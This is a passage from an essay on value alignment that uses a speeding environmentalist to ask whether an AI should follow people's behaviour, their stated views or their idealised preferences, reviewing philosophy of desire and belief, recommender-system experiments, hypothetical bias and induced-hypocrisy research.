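They built a model of online media on this idea. Each user has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, and a thoughtful self, which decides only when the impulsive one doesn't act. Suppose a user wants ten videos on average, each worth 1.5 units to her, and any extra videos are worth nothing. She could spend the time each video takes on something else worth 1 unit. If half the videos are tempting, she watches 11 on average and ends up 4 units better off than if she hadn't visited.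 If 80% are, she watches 14 and gains only 1 unit. Above about 83%, she would lose by visiting at all, so she quits. As the share of tempting videos rises towards that point, a company that measured viewing time would think it was serving her better.

The model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues say so openly, but a defender of behaviour can ask why the preferences the environmentalist states in questionnaires should outrank those she shows when she drives. Kleinberg and colleagues also accept that behaviour is often a good guide. In their model, maximising viewing time works nearly as well as maximising the user's welfare if nothing on offer is very tempting and everything is about equally valuable. Their objection to following behaviour therefore applies to the environmentalist only if she speeds more because it is tempting than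 because she values it.

Some of their methods for telling impulse from considered choice could work in a car. Online platforms can insert breaks and see whether people leave. Similarly, a car could ask her to confirm before it went above 60. If she usually said no, that would suggest she speeds on impulse, and if she kept saying yes, the speed would look more like a considered choice. She might also switch on a speed limiter at night to restrain herself in the morning, then override it at eight o'clock. Both actions are behaviour, so an AI told to follow her behaviour would still have to decide which to follow.

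Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, offer a reply that needs no questionnaire. They assume that a tempting visit to a website raises people's chance of returning only for a short time, while a worthwhile visit raises it for longer. Under that assumption, they proved that the timing of return visits can separate impulse from benefit, and their method worked on synthetic data. It wouldn't work for long-term addiction, which they leave out of the model, and it wouldn't help much with a commuter, because she will drive again tomorrow whether or not she regrets how fast she drove today.

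Another solution uses ratings as well as choices. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people think more about an item's lasting value when they rate it than when they choose it. Their recommender did better than systems that didn't account for temptation, both in simulations and on real film ratings. But a rating is a kind of statement, so this method still relies partly on the statements that behaviour was supposed to replace.

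Their work also shows why a designer who follows the questionnaire still has to predict behaviour. One of the three ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and sent it back four months later, unwatched. Recommending something worthy achieves nothing if the person ignores it. If the environmentalist's car were set to 60, she might take over and drive at 75. A setting of 68 that she left alone would then save more fuel.

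### Bad choices and missing options

Gabriel doubts that the preferences people reveal through their behaviour should have much authority, even if an AI could read them perfectly. People choose things that harm them because they are addicted, badly informed or impatient. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of doctors whose prescribing changes over the day as they get tired. A system that learned equally from all their decisions would treat the effects of tiredness as medical judgement.

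The usual reply is that someone has to decide which choices are bad, and AI designers have no special right to do it. That is a good reply when the person choosing bears the consequences. If the environmentalist wants to spend an extra 75 cents on petrol, that is her business. The reply is much less convincing for the carbon dioxide, because the people it harms had no say in how fast she drove.

Gabriel also points out that some preferences concern other people's lives, including their private behaviour, and that some are malicious. For such preferences, behaviour may be a safer measure than stated views. Tailgaters can be malicious, but a driver directly controls only her own car, while on a questionnaire she can choose rules for other people, like the drivers who wanted speed limiters only in other people's cars.

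Behaviour is a weaker guide to rare situations, such as Gabriel's example of emergencies, which matter morally but seldom appear in anyone's record. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to solve this by learning goals from ordinary driving and applying them to new cases. But sets of goals that fit the environmentalist's commute equally well imply different choices about whether to buy cleaner fuel, so there is little reason to trust them in a crash.

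The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel cites, raised two more objections. In 1973 he questioned whether anyone can infer preferences from behaviour without controversial assumptions about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved this difficulty in a general form. The reply is again that some assumptions are reasonable enough to use.

Sen's other objection, from 1999, is that people who have had hard lives and few opportunities may come to accept them and want less. An AI that learned from their choices would treat what they had settled for as what they wanted. Asking them might not help, because someone who has lowered her hopes may also say in an interview or questionnaire that she is content.

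Another weakness of behaviour as evidence is that people can choose only from the options they have. If no train runs to the environmentalist's workplace, her driving record can't show that she would rather take one, but she could say so in a questionnaire. Her speed may also depend partly on how fast everyone around her is driving.

Gabriel's most basic objection is that facts about what people do can't establish what they ought to do. Someone building a social choice AI can answer that the aim is to find out people's ethical views, whether or not those views are correct. But then it matters whether driving fast expresses an ethical view. As Armstrong and Mindermann say of revealed preference theory, failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean you wanted to fail. The environmentalist's record is good evidence of how she brakes and what she will put up with to save six minutes, but poor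 evidence of how she thinks she *should* drive, because she could leave the same record whether she saw nothing wrong with driving at 75 or was ashamed of it.

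## Following the statement

On the questionnaire, the environmentalist answers a direct question about how she thinks she should drive. A designer who follows her answer will make the car travel at 60, however fast she goes when she drives.

A considered answer is her attempt to say what her ethical view is, while her driving reflects other things as well as that view. She is late, a lorry is close behind her, and after years of the same commute her foot settles at 75 without her deciding on it. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, cites an experiment that suggests habit drives much of ordinary behaviour. Researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported feeling better, and afterwards they used the site 22% less than before. If their earlier use had only expressed what they wanted, a month's break would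 probably not have changed it so much.

She can also take responsibility for her answer. Other people can ask her to defend it, show her the fuel figures and perhaps change her mind, so her answer resembles a vote more than her speed log does.

### Wanting and valuing

Philosophers writing about free will have tried to explain why a person's words might represent her better than her actions. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. The environmentalist's wish to get home quickly is a first-order desire, and a wish not to have it would be a second-order desire. If she wants a different desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

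Frankfurt's example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. Frankfurt thinks that when this addict takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. The two men could take the drug equally often, so an AI that only counted doses would treat them alike.

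In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is just one more desire. If she wants to speed and also wants not to be moved by that desire, it isn't clear why the second desire should count as her real position and not just as another desire that conflicts with the first. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises, but Watson thought this was arbitrary.

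Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without giving the assault any value at all, even a small value that his other values outweigh. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. Something else may actually move her to act. On this view, a car that drove at 60 would give the environmentalist what she most values, even though it frustrated her strongest desire.

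The disagreement affects what the questionnaire should ask. Frankfurt's theory suggests asking whether she wants her wish to save time to govern her driving. Watson thought people usually ask which course of action is worth taking, and only rarely which of their desires should win, so his theory suggests asking what speed is worth driving at. Baum's question, how she thinks she should drive, is closer to Watson's.

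Watson also gave reasons to distrust some answers. A strong desire can bias someone's judgement while it lasts, so the car shouldn't ask her about speed ten minutes before she is due at work. Upbringing can bias it for longer. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it, and condemn it in moral terms, after she has stopped seeing any reason to. An environmentalist from a strict green household might likewise tick 60 because of how she was raised.

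Watson also wrote that if someone were never even inclined to act on a value she claimed, that would count against her really having it. She would pass this lenient test if she drove slowly on a few trips, or if she set a speed limiter at night and overrode it in the morning.

### Meaning it without living by it

Schwitzgebel, who studied the ethics professors with Rust, describes a harder case in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a job applicant is capable if the applicant is black.

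Schwitzgebel does not answer yes or no to whether Juliet believes in equality. In his view, believing something means having a cluster of tendencies: to assert it, to feel surprised by evidence against it, and to plan and act on it. Juliet has some of these and lacks others, so she is in between, much as a man of five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) extends the account to desires and other attitudes, so the account can cover the environmentalist whether her view about speed is a belief or something more like a commitment.

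Suppose she says drivers should keep to 60, argues for it at dinner and winces when she sees her speed log, but never leaves home six minutes earlier and doesn't mind when a taxi driver does 75. By this standard, she only partly holds the view she gave on her questionnaire.

Other philosophers think a person's questionnaire answers are the better guide to what she believes. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, whose work Schwitzgebel discusses, hold that belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. On this view, Juliet believes in equality, and her biased reactions are something else, which Gendler calls "alief". Their view fits another of Schwitzgebel's examples rather well. Ben reads and understands an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he still drives towards it the next two mornings. It would be odd to argue with Ben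 about whether the bridge is closed, because he only needs reminding.

A car could try the same thing with the environmentalist by displaying her stated speed at the start of each trip. Her speeding would look like Ben's wrong turns if she then slowed down, but not if she read the reminder every morning and still drove at 75.

Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that the choice of a standard for belief is partly practical. Daniel, a graduate student, says with passion that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as professors, and then talks down to the man clearing his table. If sincerely saying it were enough for believing it, Daniel could feel satisfied with himself. A stricter standard would prompt him to look at how he lives. That is a good reason for Daniel to use the stricter standard, but a weaker one for an AI that has to choose a speed rather than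 credit anyone with virtue.

Classifying her as in between also doesn't determine how fast the car should go. Driving at 67 would match neither what she says nor what she does. But Schwitzgebel allows a plain yes or no for a limited purpose. Someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, and a black student deciding whether to take her class can say that she doesn't. By the same reasoning, an AI that counts the environmentalist's vote on a speed limit should record that she favours slow driving, but an AI that predicts how much petrol she will buy should not.

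### Huckleberry Finn

In all these cases the stated ethics are better than the conduct, but the reverse also happens. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, an enslaved man, to escape. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, and out of guilt he sets out to turn Jim in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he feels that he has done wrong. An AI that took Huck's ethics from a questionnaire would help to return Jim to his owner.

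The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the case famous in 1974. He saw it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles. Nomy Arpaly later argued that Huck deserves moral credit. She thought that Huck had come to see Jim as a person much like himself through their time together, and that he responded to this even though he would never call it a moral reason.

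If Bennett is right, the questionnaire measures Huck's morality correctly, and the mistake is in his morality, which is terrible. The mistake is in the questionnaire if Arpaly is right, because it misses much of what Huck cares about morally. Asking him again in Watson's cool moment would not help, because on calm reflection he would still say that he ought to return Jim.

A designer can't just switch to behaviour whenever behaviour is better, since that means judging which is better, and social choice was supposed to avoid this. Looking at who benefits from the departure requires less moral judgement. A departure looks like temptation if it benefits the person who makes it, and more like concern if it leaves her worse off. The environmentalist departs from her stated view to save herself six minutes at other people's expense, whereas Huck departs from his at some risk to himself, for someone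 else's sake. This clue can be misleading, because a gang member who lies to the police for a friend also takes a risk for someone else.

### Turning an answer into an instruction

The rule "drive at 60" is simple but incomplete. She presumably doesn't want the car to do 60 on the way to a hospital. To handle such cases, the software needs the trade-off behind her answer. If her time is worth $20 an hour, her driving implies that she values avoiding a tonne of emissions at $660 at most, while her answer implies that she values it at $660 or more.

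The software can test this by asking whether she would pay an extra dollar for cleaner fuel that saves two kilograms, or $500 a tonne. If she says no, her 60 doesn't come from that trade-off. It might be a rule she thinks decent drivers follow, or just a number that sounded responsible.

Her answer also depends on which question she is asked. Asked "How should you drive?", she says 60. Asked "How should people drive?", she might say 65, because she doesn't want to impose her own standard on everyone. Asked "How do you want your car to drive?", she might say 70, because it sounds like a question about what she would enjoy. She could be sincere each time. Similarly, the American drivers who wanted speed limiters only in other people's cars favoured a rule that they didn't want their own cars to follow.

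Changing one word in a question can change people's answers. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked people how much they would "ideally" want to read various news articles and how much they "actually" wanted to. The articles that the researchers' software picked as ideal for each person got an average rating of 65 out of 100 with "ideally" and 52 with "actually".

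Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that letting people write whatever they like doesn't solve the problem. They asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network BlueSky. A language model then interviewed some participants about the feed's purpose, the topics it should include and what would make a post useful or annoying. Others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone. Software built a feed from each description. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on their revised description, 29% preferred the one based on their first description and 23% were neutral. Among those given written guidance, preferences split about evenly.

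People apparently don't notice what they left out until someone raises the awkward cases, such as the hospital. But an interviewer that raises such cases can also suggest answers, and nearly three in ten people liked the result less than what they had written on their own.

Another method starts from broad values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes software that reordered posts from people's Twitter timelines according to values that scored highly on their questionnaires. People don't have to write detailed instructions, but the software has to decide which posts express a value. If the environmentalist's questionnaire recorded only that she cares about nature, her car would have to work out a speed from that.

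### Giving people what they say they want

Recommendation systems are the best-studied case of software choosing between what people say and what they do. Khambatta and colleagues had 898 people rate 52 posts of news articles, and used the ratings to train models of "actual" and "ideal" preferences. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by actual preference, by ideal preference or at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles.

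| Outcome | Article chosen by "actual" preference | Article chosen by "ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (1–7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
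| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Following ideals therefore meant fewer clicks for the company and somewhat less enjoyment for readers, but readers thought they were better off. Three features of the design weaken this as support for the questionnaire. Both preferences were answers to questions, so the experiment never compared what people said with what they did. Most of the outcomes were also answers to questions, which favours ideals in the way that Ellis and Huang's use of later choices favoured behaviour. And the ideal articles demanded little sacrifice. In the training data, they scored only 4 points lower than their rivals on how much people actually wanted to read them, and 15 points higher on the ideal scale. The environmentalist might find six minutes a day a bigger sacrifice.

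*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compares users' stated preferences with the output of a real system that followed behaviour. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting what people would click on, reply to or linger over. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked the users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

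Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the latest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). So selecting tweets based on behaviour worked tolerably well overall but badly for politics, where people are more likely to have ethical views.

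Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each person's top ten. The tweets in this feed were less angry and hostile than those in the algorithm's. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers also saw fewer tweets from their opponents. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side fixed most of this, but the researchers chose that rule, not the users.

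Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have kept using it. Twitter's own tests had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site than the latest tweets did. The pool was also small, with about 20 tweets per person, and the algorithm had picked half of them.

Newer work adds less than one might expect. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers asked them to build a feed for an invented person, partly to reduce the pressure to look good. Participants found these feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds' news sources were more reliable. But choosing for an invented person is easier than choosing for oneself,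 just as an environmentalist would find it easier to set the speed of somebody else's car than of her own.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a far bigger trial, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Expert judges chose the rankings for their likely social benefits, so the trial didn't test users' own stated preferences. But it shows that researchers could test those preferences on real feeds, and for long enough to see who gives up.

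### When answers cost nothing

Economists have measured hypothetical bias, the amount by which people overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2005 and found that the median hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the real one, with much higher ratios in a few studies. In 2020 Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt pooled 77 studies of consumer goods and put the average overstatement at about 21%.

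If the environmentalist says she would pay $200 to prevent a tonne of emissions, these figures suggest that her real value is about $150 to $165. She would have to state about $800 to $890 for her real value to reach the $660 that would justify driving at 60. These corrections are rough, because an average across many people and products is weak evidence of how much one woman values the climate.

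People can also understate what they would pay. In 2005, David Brownstone and Kenneth Small reviewed evidence from two roads in southern California where drivers could pay to use a faster lane. Drivers' real choices implied that they valued time saved on the morning commute at $20 to $40 an hour, but their answers to hypothetical questions implied less than half as much. This may be because people overestimate delays. If ten minutes in a queue feel like twenty, a driver will pay as much to avoid them as she says she would pay to avoid twenty.

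The difference matters for any AI that has to guess what the environmentalist's time is worth. Her fast driving implies a limit on how much she cares about the climate, and the lower the AI's guess, the lower that limit. If the AI learned the value of her time from a questionnaire and her concern for the climate from her driving, it could greatly underestimate that concern.

Defenders of the questionnaire can reply that hypothetical bias is an error only if the question was what she *would* pay. If the question is what she *should* do, a gap between her answer and her conduct is the conflict the AI has to resolve, and calling it a bias assumes that her conduct is right. The questionnaire can also be made less hypothetical by letting her answers set her car's speed for the next month, since she will then have to live with the six minutes.

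Attaching a real consequence to her answer does less to counter the wish to look good. Drivers seem to overstate how often they move over for stopped vehicles, and someone who misreports her behaviour to make a good impression may misreport her principles too. Keeping her answers private helps, since her car can act on her choice without her friends knowing what it was, but it helps less if she is also trying to impress herself.

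People may also answer strategically when the AI combines their views. Suppose ten people share a fleet of cars whose speed is the average of their answers. Nine say 70, and the environmentalist wants 68. If she answers honestly, the average is 69.8, but she can bring it down to 68 by answering 50. If the software used the median, exaggerating would not change the speed. In a car that follows only her answer, she has no reason to exaggerate unless she expects the software to discount what she says.

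### Asking for reasons

Morewedge and colleagues favour using stated preferences but deny that these could fully replace behaviour, because people often can't explain their own preferences. For example, someone may know that the nachos look better to her than the salad without knowing why. Ellis and Huang's participants had similar trouble putting their taste for risk into words.

The objection is less serious for the environmentalist's view that she should drive at 60. That view is a standard, not a report on how her mind works, so she can hold herself to it and defend it without knowing what made her adopt it.

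Still, the AI needs to know something about her reasons to apply her answer to a new situation. Suppose she buys an electric car and charges it from solar panels. Most of her reason for choosing 60 has gone if she wanted to cut emissions, but it still holds if she chose 60 because slower cars kill fewer people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences leave out this information, since a ranking of 60 above 75 looks the same whether it comes from principle, habit or social pressure. The paper says free text isn't much better, because people fill it with slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a political side.

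The proposed "thick models of value" restrict what can count as a value and record how it bears on other values and on choices. One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about a difficult decision, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive, rather than whether they are for or against abortion. It keeps only the considerations that matter to them as more than a means to something else.

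An interview of this kind might show that the environmentalist answered 60 out of concern for people who breathe her exhaust, and that she speeds to have dinner with her children. Both would then count as values, and the car would have to weigh a real conflict between them, whereas the questionnaire had shown only a virtuous answer and a bad habit.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also acknowledge that such models rest on a view of what a value is, though not of which values are right. That view gives the designer some power over the answer. If the environmentalist tells the interviewer that 60 is the right speed and can give no further reason, somebody has to decide whether she has stated a principle or repeated a slogan.

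## Following what she would want on reflection

The environmentalist drives out of habit and often in a hurry, and she may have ticked 60 on the questionnaire without working out how much it would inconvenience her or how much harm it would spare others. A designer could therefore treat both her driving and her answer as provisional and have the car follow her idealised preference, which is what she would want if she knew more and had thought the matter through.

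### True preferences and extrapolated volition

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential version of this idea in 1977. He called the preferences that a person's behaviour shows, mistakes included, her manifest preferences. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences, except antisocial ones such as those that come from envy or malice. A spiteful person might remain spiteful even after careful thought, so excluding those preferences requires a moral judgement from somebody else.

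Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from a similar distinction. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". A driver who thinks she drives at 65 but actually drives at 75 may be making the same kind of mistake as Fred.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. A machine that could read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and wants to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Here the machine corrects Fred's desires as well as his factual beliefs. Yudkowsky's definition allows this because it includes what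 we would wish if we "were more the people we wished we were", which draws on the desires about desires that interested Frankfurt.

For the environmentalist, that condition could favour either measurement. If she wishes she were less impatient, her idealised self probably drives more slowly. If she wishes she could shake off the guilt of a strict green upbringing, her idealised self may drive at 75 without it.

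Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, whom Baum quotes, hoped that reflection "may dissolve the contradictions within each person's current preferences". They meant reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But the environmentalist could reconcile her principle about speed with her judgement about this morning's trip by settling on 60, 75 or any speed in between.

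### Where her reflection could end

Facts would settle part of the matter, but her reaction to them could depend on whether she considered a single trip or a whole year. Driving at 60 adds six minutes to a trip and prevents 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If she commutes both ways, five days a week for 48 weeks, it adds 48 hours a year and prevents about 0.9 tonnes. The ratio of time to carbon dioxide is the same, so a perfectly careful reasoner would reach the same verdict from either pair of numbers. A real driver might dismiss 1.9 kilograms but be shocked by 0.9 tonnes, or she might gladly give up six minutes but refuse to give up more than a working week.

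Other questions are moral rather than factual. She would have to decide whether it is still wrong to cause a harm too small for anyone to notice, whether buying a hybrid was already her fair share, and how much of her own time she can be morally required to give.

She might end up driving more slowly. Suppose she realises that she spends the six minutes she saves looking at her phone in the car park, and that her time on those mornings is worth much less than $20 an hour. If she would pay $200 to prevent a tonne of emissions, the slow trip is better for her if her time is worth less than about $11.30 an hour.

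Reflection could instead change her ethics. She may notice that she cares about the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and that her speed matters only because driving faster adds more. If someone can reliably prevent emissions for $200 a tonne, she can drive at 75, pay 38 cents to cancel the extra 1.9 kilograms and still be 87 cents better off than on the slow trip. She would then replace her rule about speed with one about paying for her emissions.

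Or she might still think that driving at 60 is better but conclude that she has no duty to drive at that speed. Many people see giving a kidney to a stranger this way, as admirable but optional. She could also decide that the duty falls on governments, vote for a lower speed limit and drive with the traffic until they introduce one. She would then keep driving as she does now and no longer see anything in it to correct.

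To follow her idealised preference, the car would have to predict which of these conclusions she would reach. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for a conflict that would survive her reflection, so that she would resent a slow car for making her late and a fast one for burning fuel. "Spread" means that the outcome is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on which friend she talks to first. When muddle and spread are too great, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down. A car on a motorway has to travel at some speed, so somebody would have to choose a default.

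Yudkowsky designed his proposal for humanity as a whole, and he would give more weight to wishes that are strong and clear. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the environmentalist stayed torn, she could have less influence than a neighbour who loves speed and sees nothing wrong with it.

Yudkowsky's remaining term, "distance", measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. He thinks that someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept the friend's decision. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better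 and acted on his behalf.

Yudkowsky thinks that different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, but that exception does not obviously cover a carmaker. If the environmentalist would agree as soon as she saw the fuel figures, the car can show them to her and let her decide. The car needs to predict what she would want on reflection only when she would not readily agree, which is also when she has most reason to distrust the prediction.

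### Who decides how she reflects

Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's ethics. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argued in 2006 that having children is wrong because being brought into existence can harm people but cannot benefit them. This view implies that humanity should die out. Benatar reached it by careful thought, and Baum presumes that Benatar did not wish for human extinction beforehand. Baum argues that in this case an AI that measured the idealised view would get a worse result than one that measured the common-sense view. He leaves open whether such cases are rare.

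The environmentalist's principle could lead to extremes too. If it is wrong to emit carbon dioxide to save six minutes, it may also be wrong to emit it for a day at the beach. Driving at 60 is not a natural stopping point either, since a typical petrol car uses even less fuel at 55. A car that took her principle further than she ever had might refuse to drive her at all.

A defender of idealised preferences can say that Benatar has not finished reflecting, and that he would find the flaw in his reasoning if he knew more or thought better. That may be true, but if she says this about every unwelcome result, she is using her own ethics to decide when reflection is complete.

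A better reply draws on Baum's point about wise crowds, that calling one set of answers better requires an independent standard. Calling Benatar's considered view worse requires one too. A designer who wants to follow Benatar's ethics, whatever they are, can't prefer his earlier views just because they are more comfortable. Baum could accept this, because he concludes only that idealising people's views is a contentious ethical decision with large consequences.

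The designer also has to specify how the person is imagined to reflect, including whether she thinks alone or with others, how long she takes and what happens to any contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky's AI would imagine that people "had grown up farther together", partly because he expects company to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the most distinguished moral philosophy. The environmentalist might slow down to 60 after an evening alone with the fuel figures, or decide that she worries too much after a month among colleagues who all drive at 75.

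Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes govern the process, so the AI would ask her which of her desires she wants it to consider. This is circular in the same way as letting the AI choose its own measurement, because the AI must first decide whether to ask her as she is now or an idealised version of her.

A more modest solution is to try several methods of reflection and compare the results. If short and long reflection, alone and in company, all lead her to 60, the designer's choice between them doesn't affect the outcome. If they lead to different speeds, she may have no settled idealised preference. Comparing methods would give the designer less power over the outcome than picking the questionnaire or the driving record, provided that the AI's predictions are reasonably accurate.

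### Whether there is a consistent self to find

Economists used to assume that people's preferences are stable and do not depend on context, and judged policies by how well they satisfied those preferences. When experiments undermined the assumption, many economists treated the inconsistencies as mistakes and tried to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who "purify" preferences in this way implicitly picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assume that removing the errors would reveal consistent preferences.

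The environmentalist may have no settled preference for reflection to reveal. Even with every fact, perfect logic and complete self-control, she might care more about the climate when she is sitting at her kitchen table and more about her time when she is driving on an empty road. Neither feeling is a reasoning error that an AI could correct. The objection is weaker against simple cases like the diamond, since Fred can be wrong about which box holds it even if his wishes as a whole are inconsistent.

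*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without relying on an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On a structural account, a purified preference can be a standard of coherence that someone applies to her attitudes, so it need not already exist inside her.

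That deals with the psychological objection, but it doesn't determine how fast the car should go. Coherence requires only that her principle and her conduct stop conflicting, which she could achieve by slowing down, giving up the principle or deciding that 60 is optional.

### Showing people their own hypocrisy

Psychologists have studied what people do when someone points out a conflict like the environmentalist's, though nobody can observe her ideal reflection itself. In a method called induced hypocrisy, participants first speak up for something they already support, such as saving water, and then recall times when they failed to do it. The method relies on cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find inconsistent thoughts unpleasant and change their attitudes or behaviour to relieve the discomfort.

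Stone and Fernandez reviewed this research in 2008 and concluded that people are most likely to change their behaviour if they publicly advocate a behaviour and then privately recall their own recent failures to follow it. Baum cited the review to show that people often disagree with their own behaviour, but the review is mainly about how to get them to change it.

*Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment on 80 women leaving a university swimming pool during a Californian drought. All said they favoured saving water. Some answered questions from a researcher posing as a water conservation officer, which reminded them that they sometimes wasted water in the shower. Others printed their names on a flyer urging people to take shorter showers. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. A second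 researcher, who did not know which group each woman was in, showered nearby and timed her shower.

The women who did both showered for an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 2 seconds in the control group. Those who only answered the questions or only signed the flyer averaged a little over four minutes. In each of these three groups, 14 of the 20 women turned off the water while soaping or shampooing, compared with 7 of 20 in the control group.

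The women who did both differed significantly from those who did neither, but not from those who did only one, and an overall test of the four groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that drawing attention to someone's standards can change what she does next, but weak evidence that making her feel like a hypocrite works better than a simple reminder.

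*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies of induced hypocrisy, in which people typically advocate a behaviour and are then reminded of their own failures to practise it. The procedure made people more likely to intend to change and to actually change. Reminding them of their failures could have this effect even without the advocacy. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether dissonance was the reason. The findings suggest that the environmentalist's car might get her to slow down just by showing her the speed log.

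In these studies people's behaviour moved closer to what they had said, which seems to favour the questionnaire, but the researchers were trying to produce that change. Nobody asked the swimmers to reconsider whether five minutes was a reasonable length for a shower. Pressure can also backfire. Dickerson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which prominent signs asked people to take shorter showers, and some people sabotaged the signs and took very long ones.

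### Showing people that they broke their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people resolve conflicts between their choices and the rules they endorsed by changing either one. The 110 participants, mostly students, considered six rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants endorsed a rule by letting it make a choice for them that could determine their pay. About 85% endorsed each sensible rule, and about 10% endorsed rules that recommended the opposite.

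The participants next answered lottery questions that Nielsen and Rehbeck picked because people tend to break the rules when answering them. Endorsing a rule made people no less likely to break it. The participants then saw each broken rule beside the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, withdraw their endorsement, do both or do nothing. A later online experiment with 500 people focused on the "independence" rule, under which mixing the same third lottery into two options should not change which one a person prefers.

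| Rule that people had endorsed and broken | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensible rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
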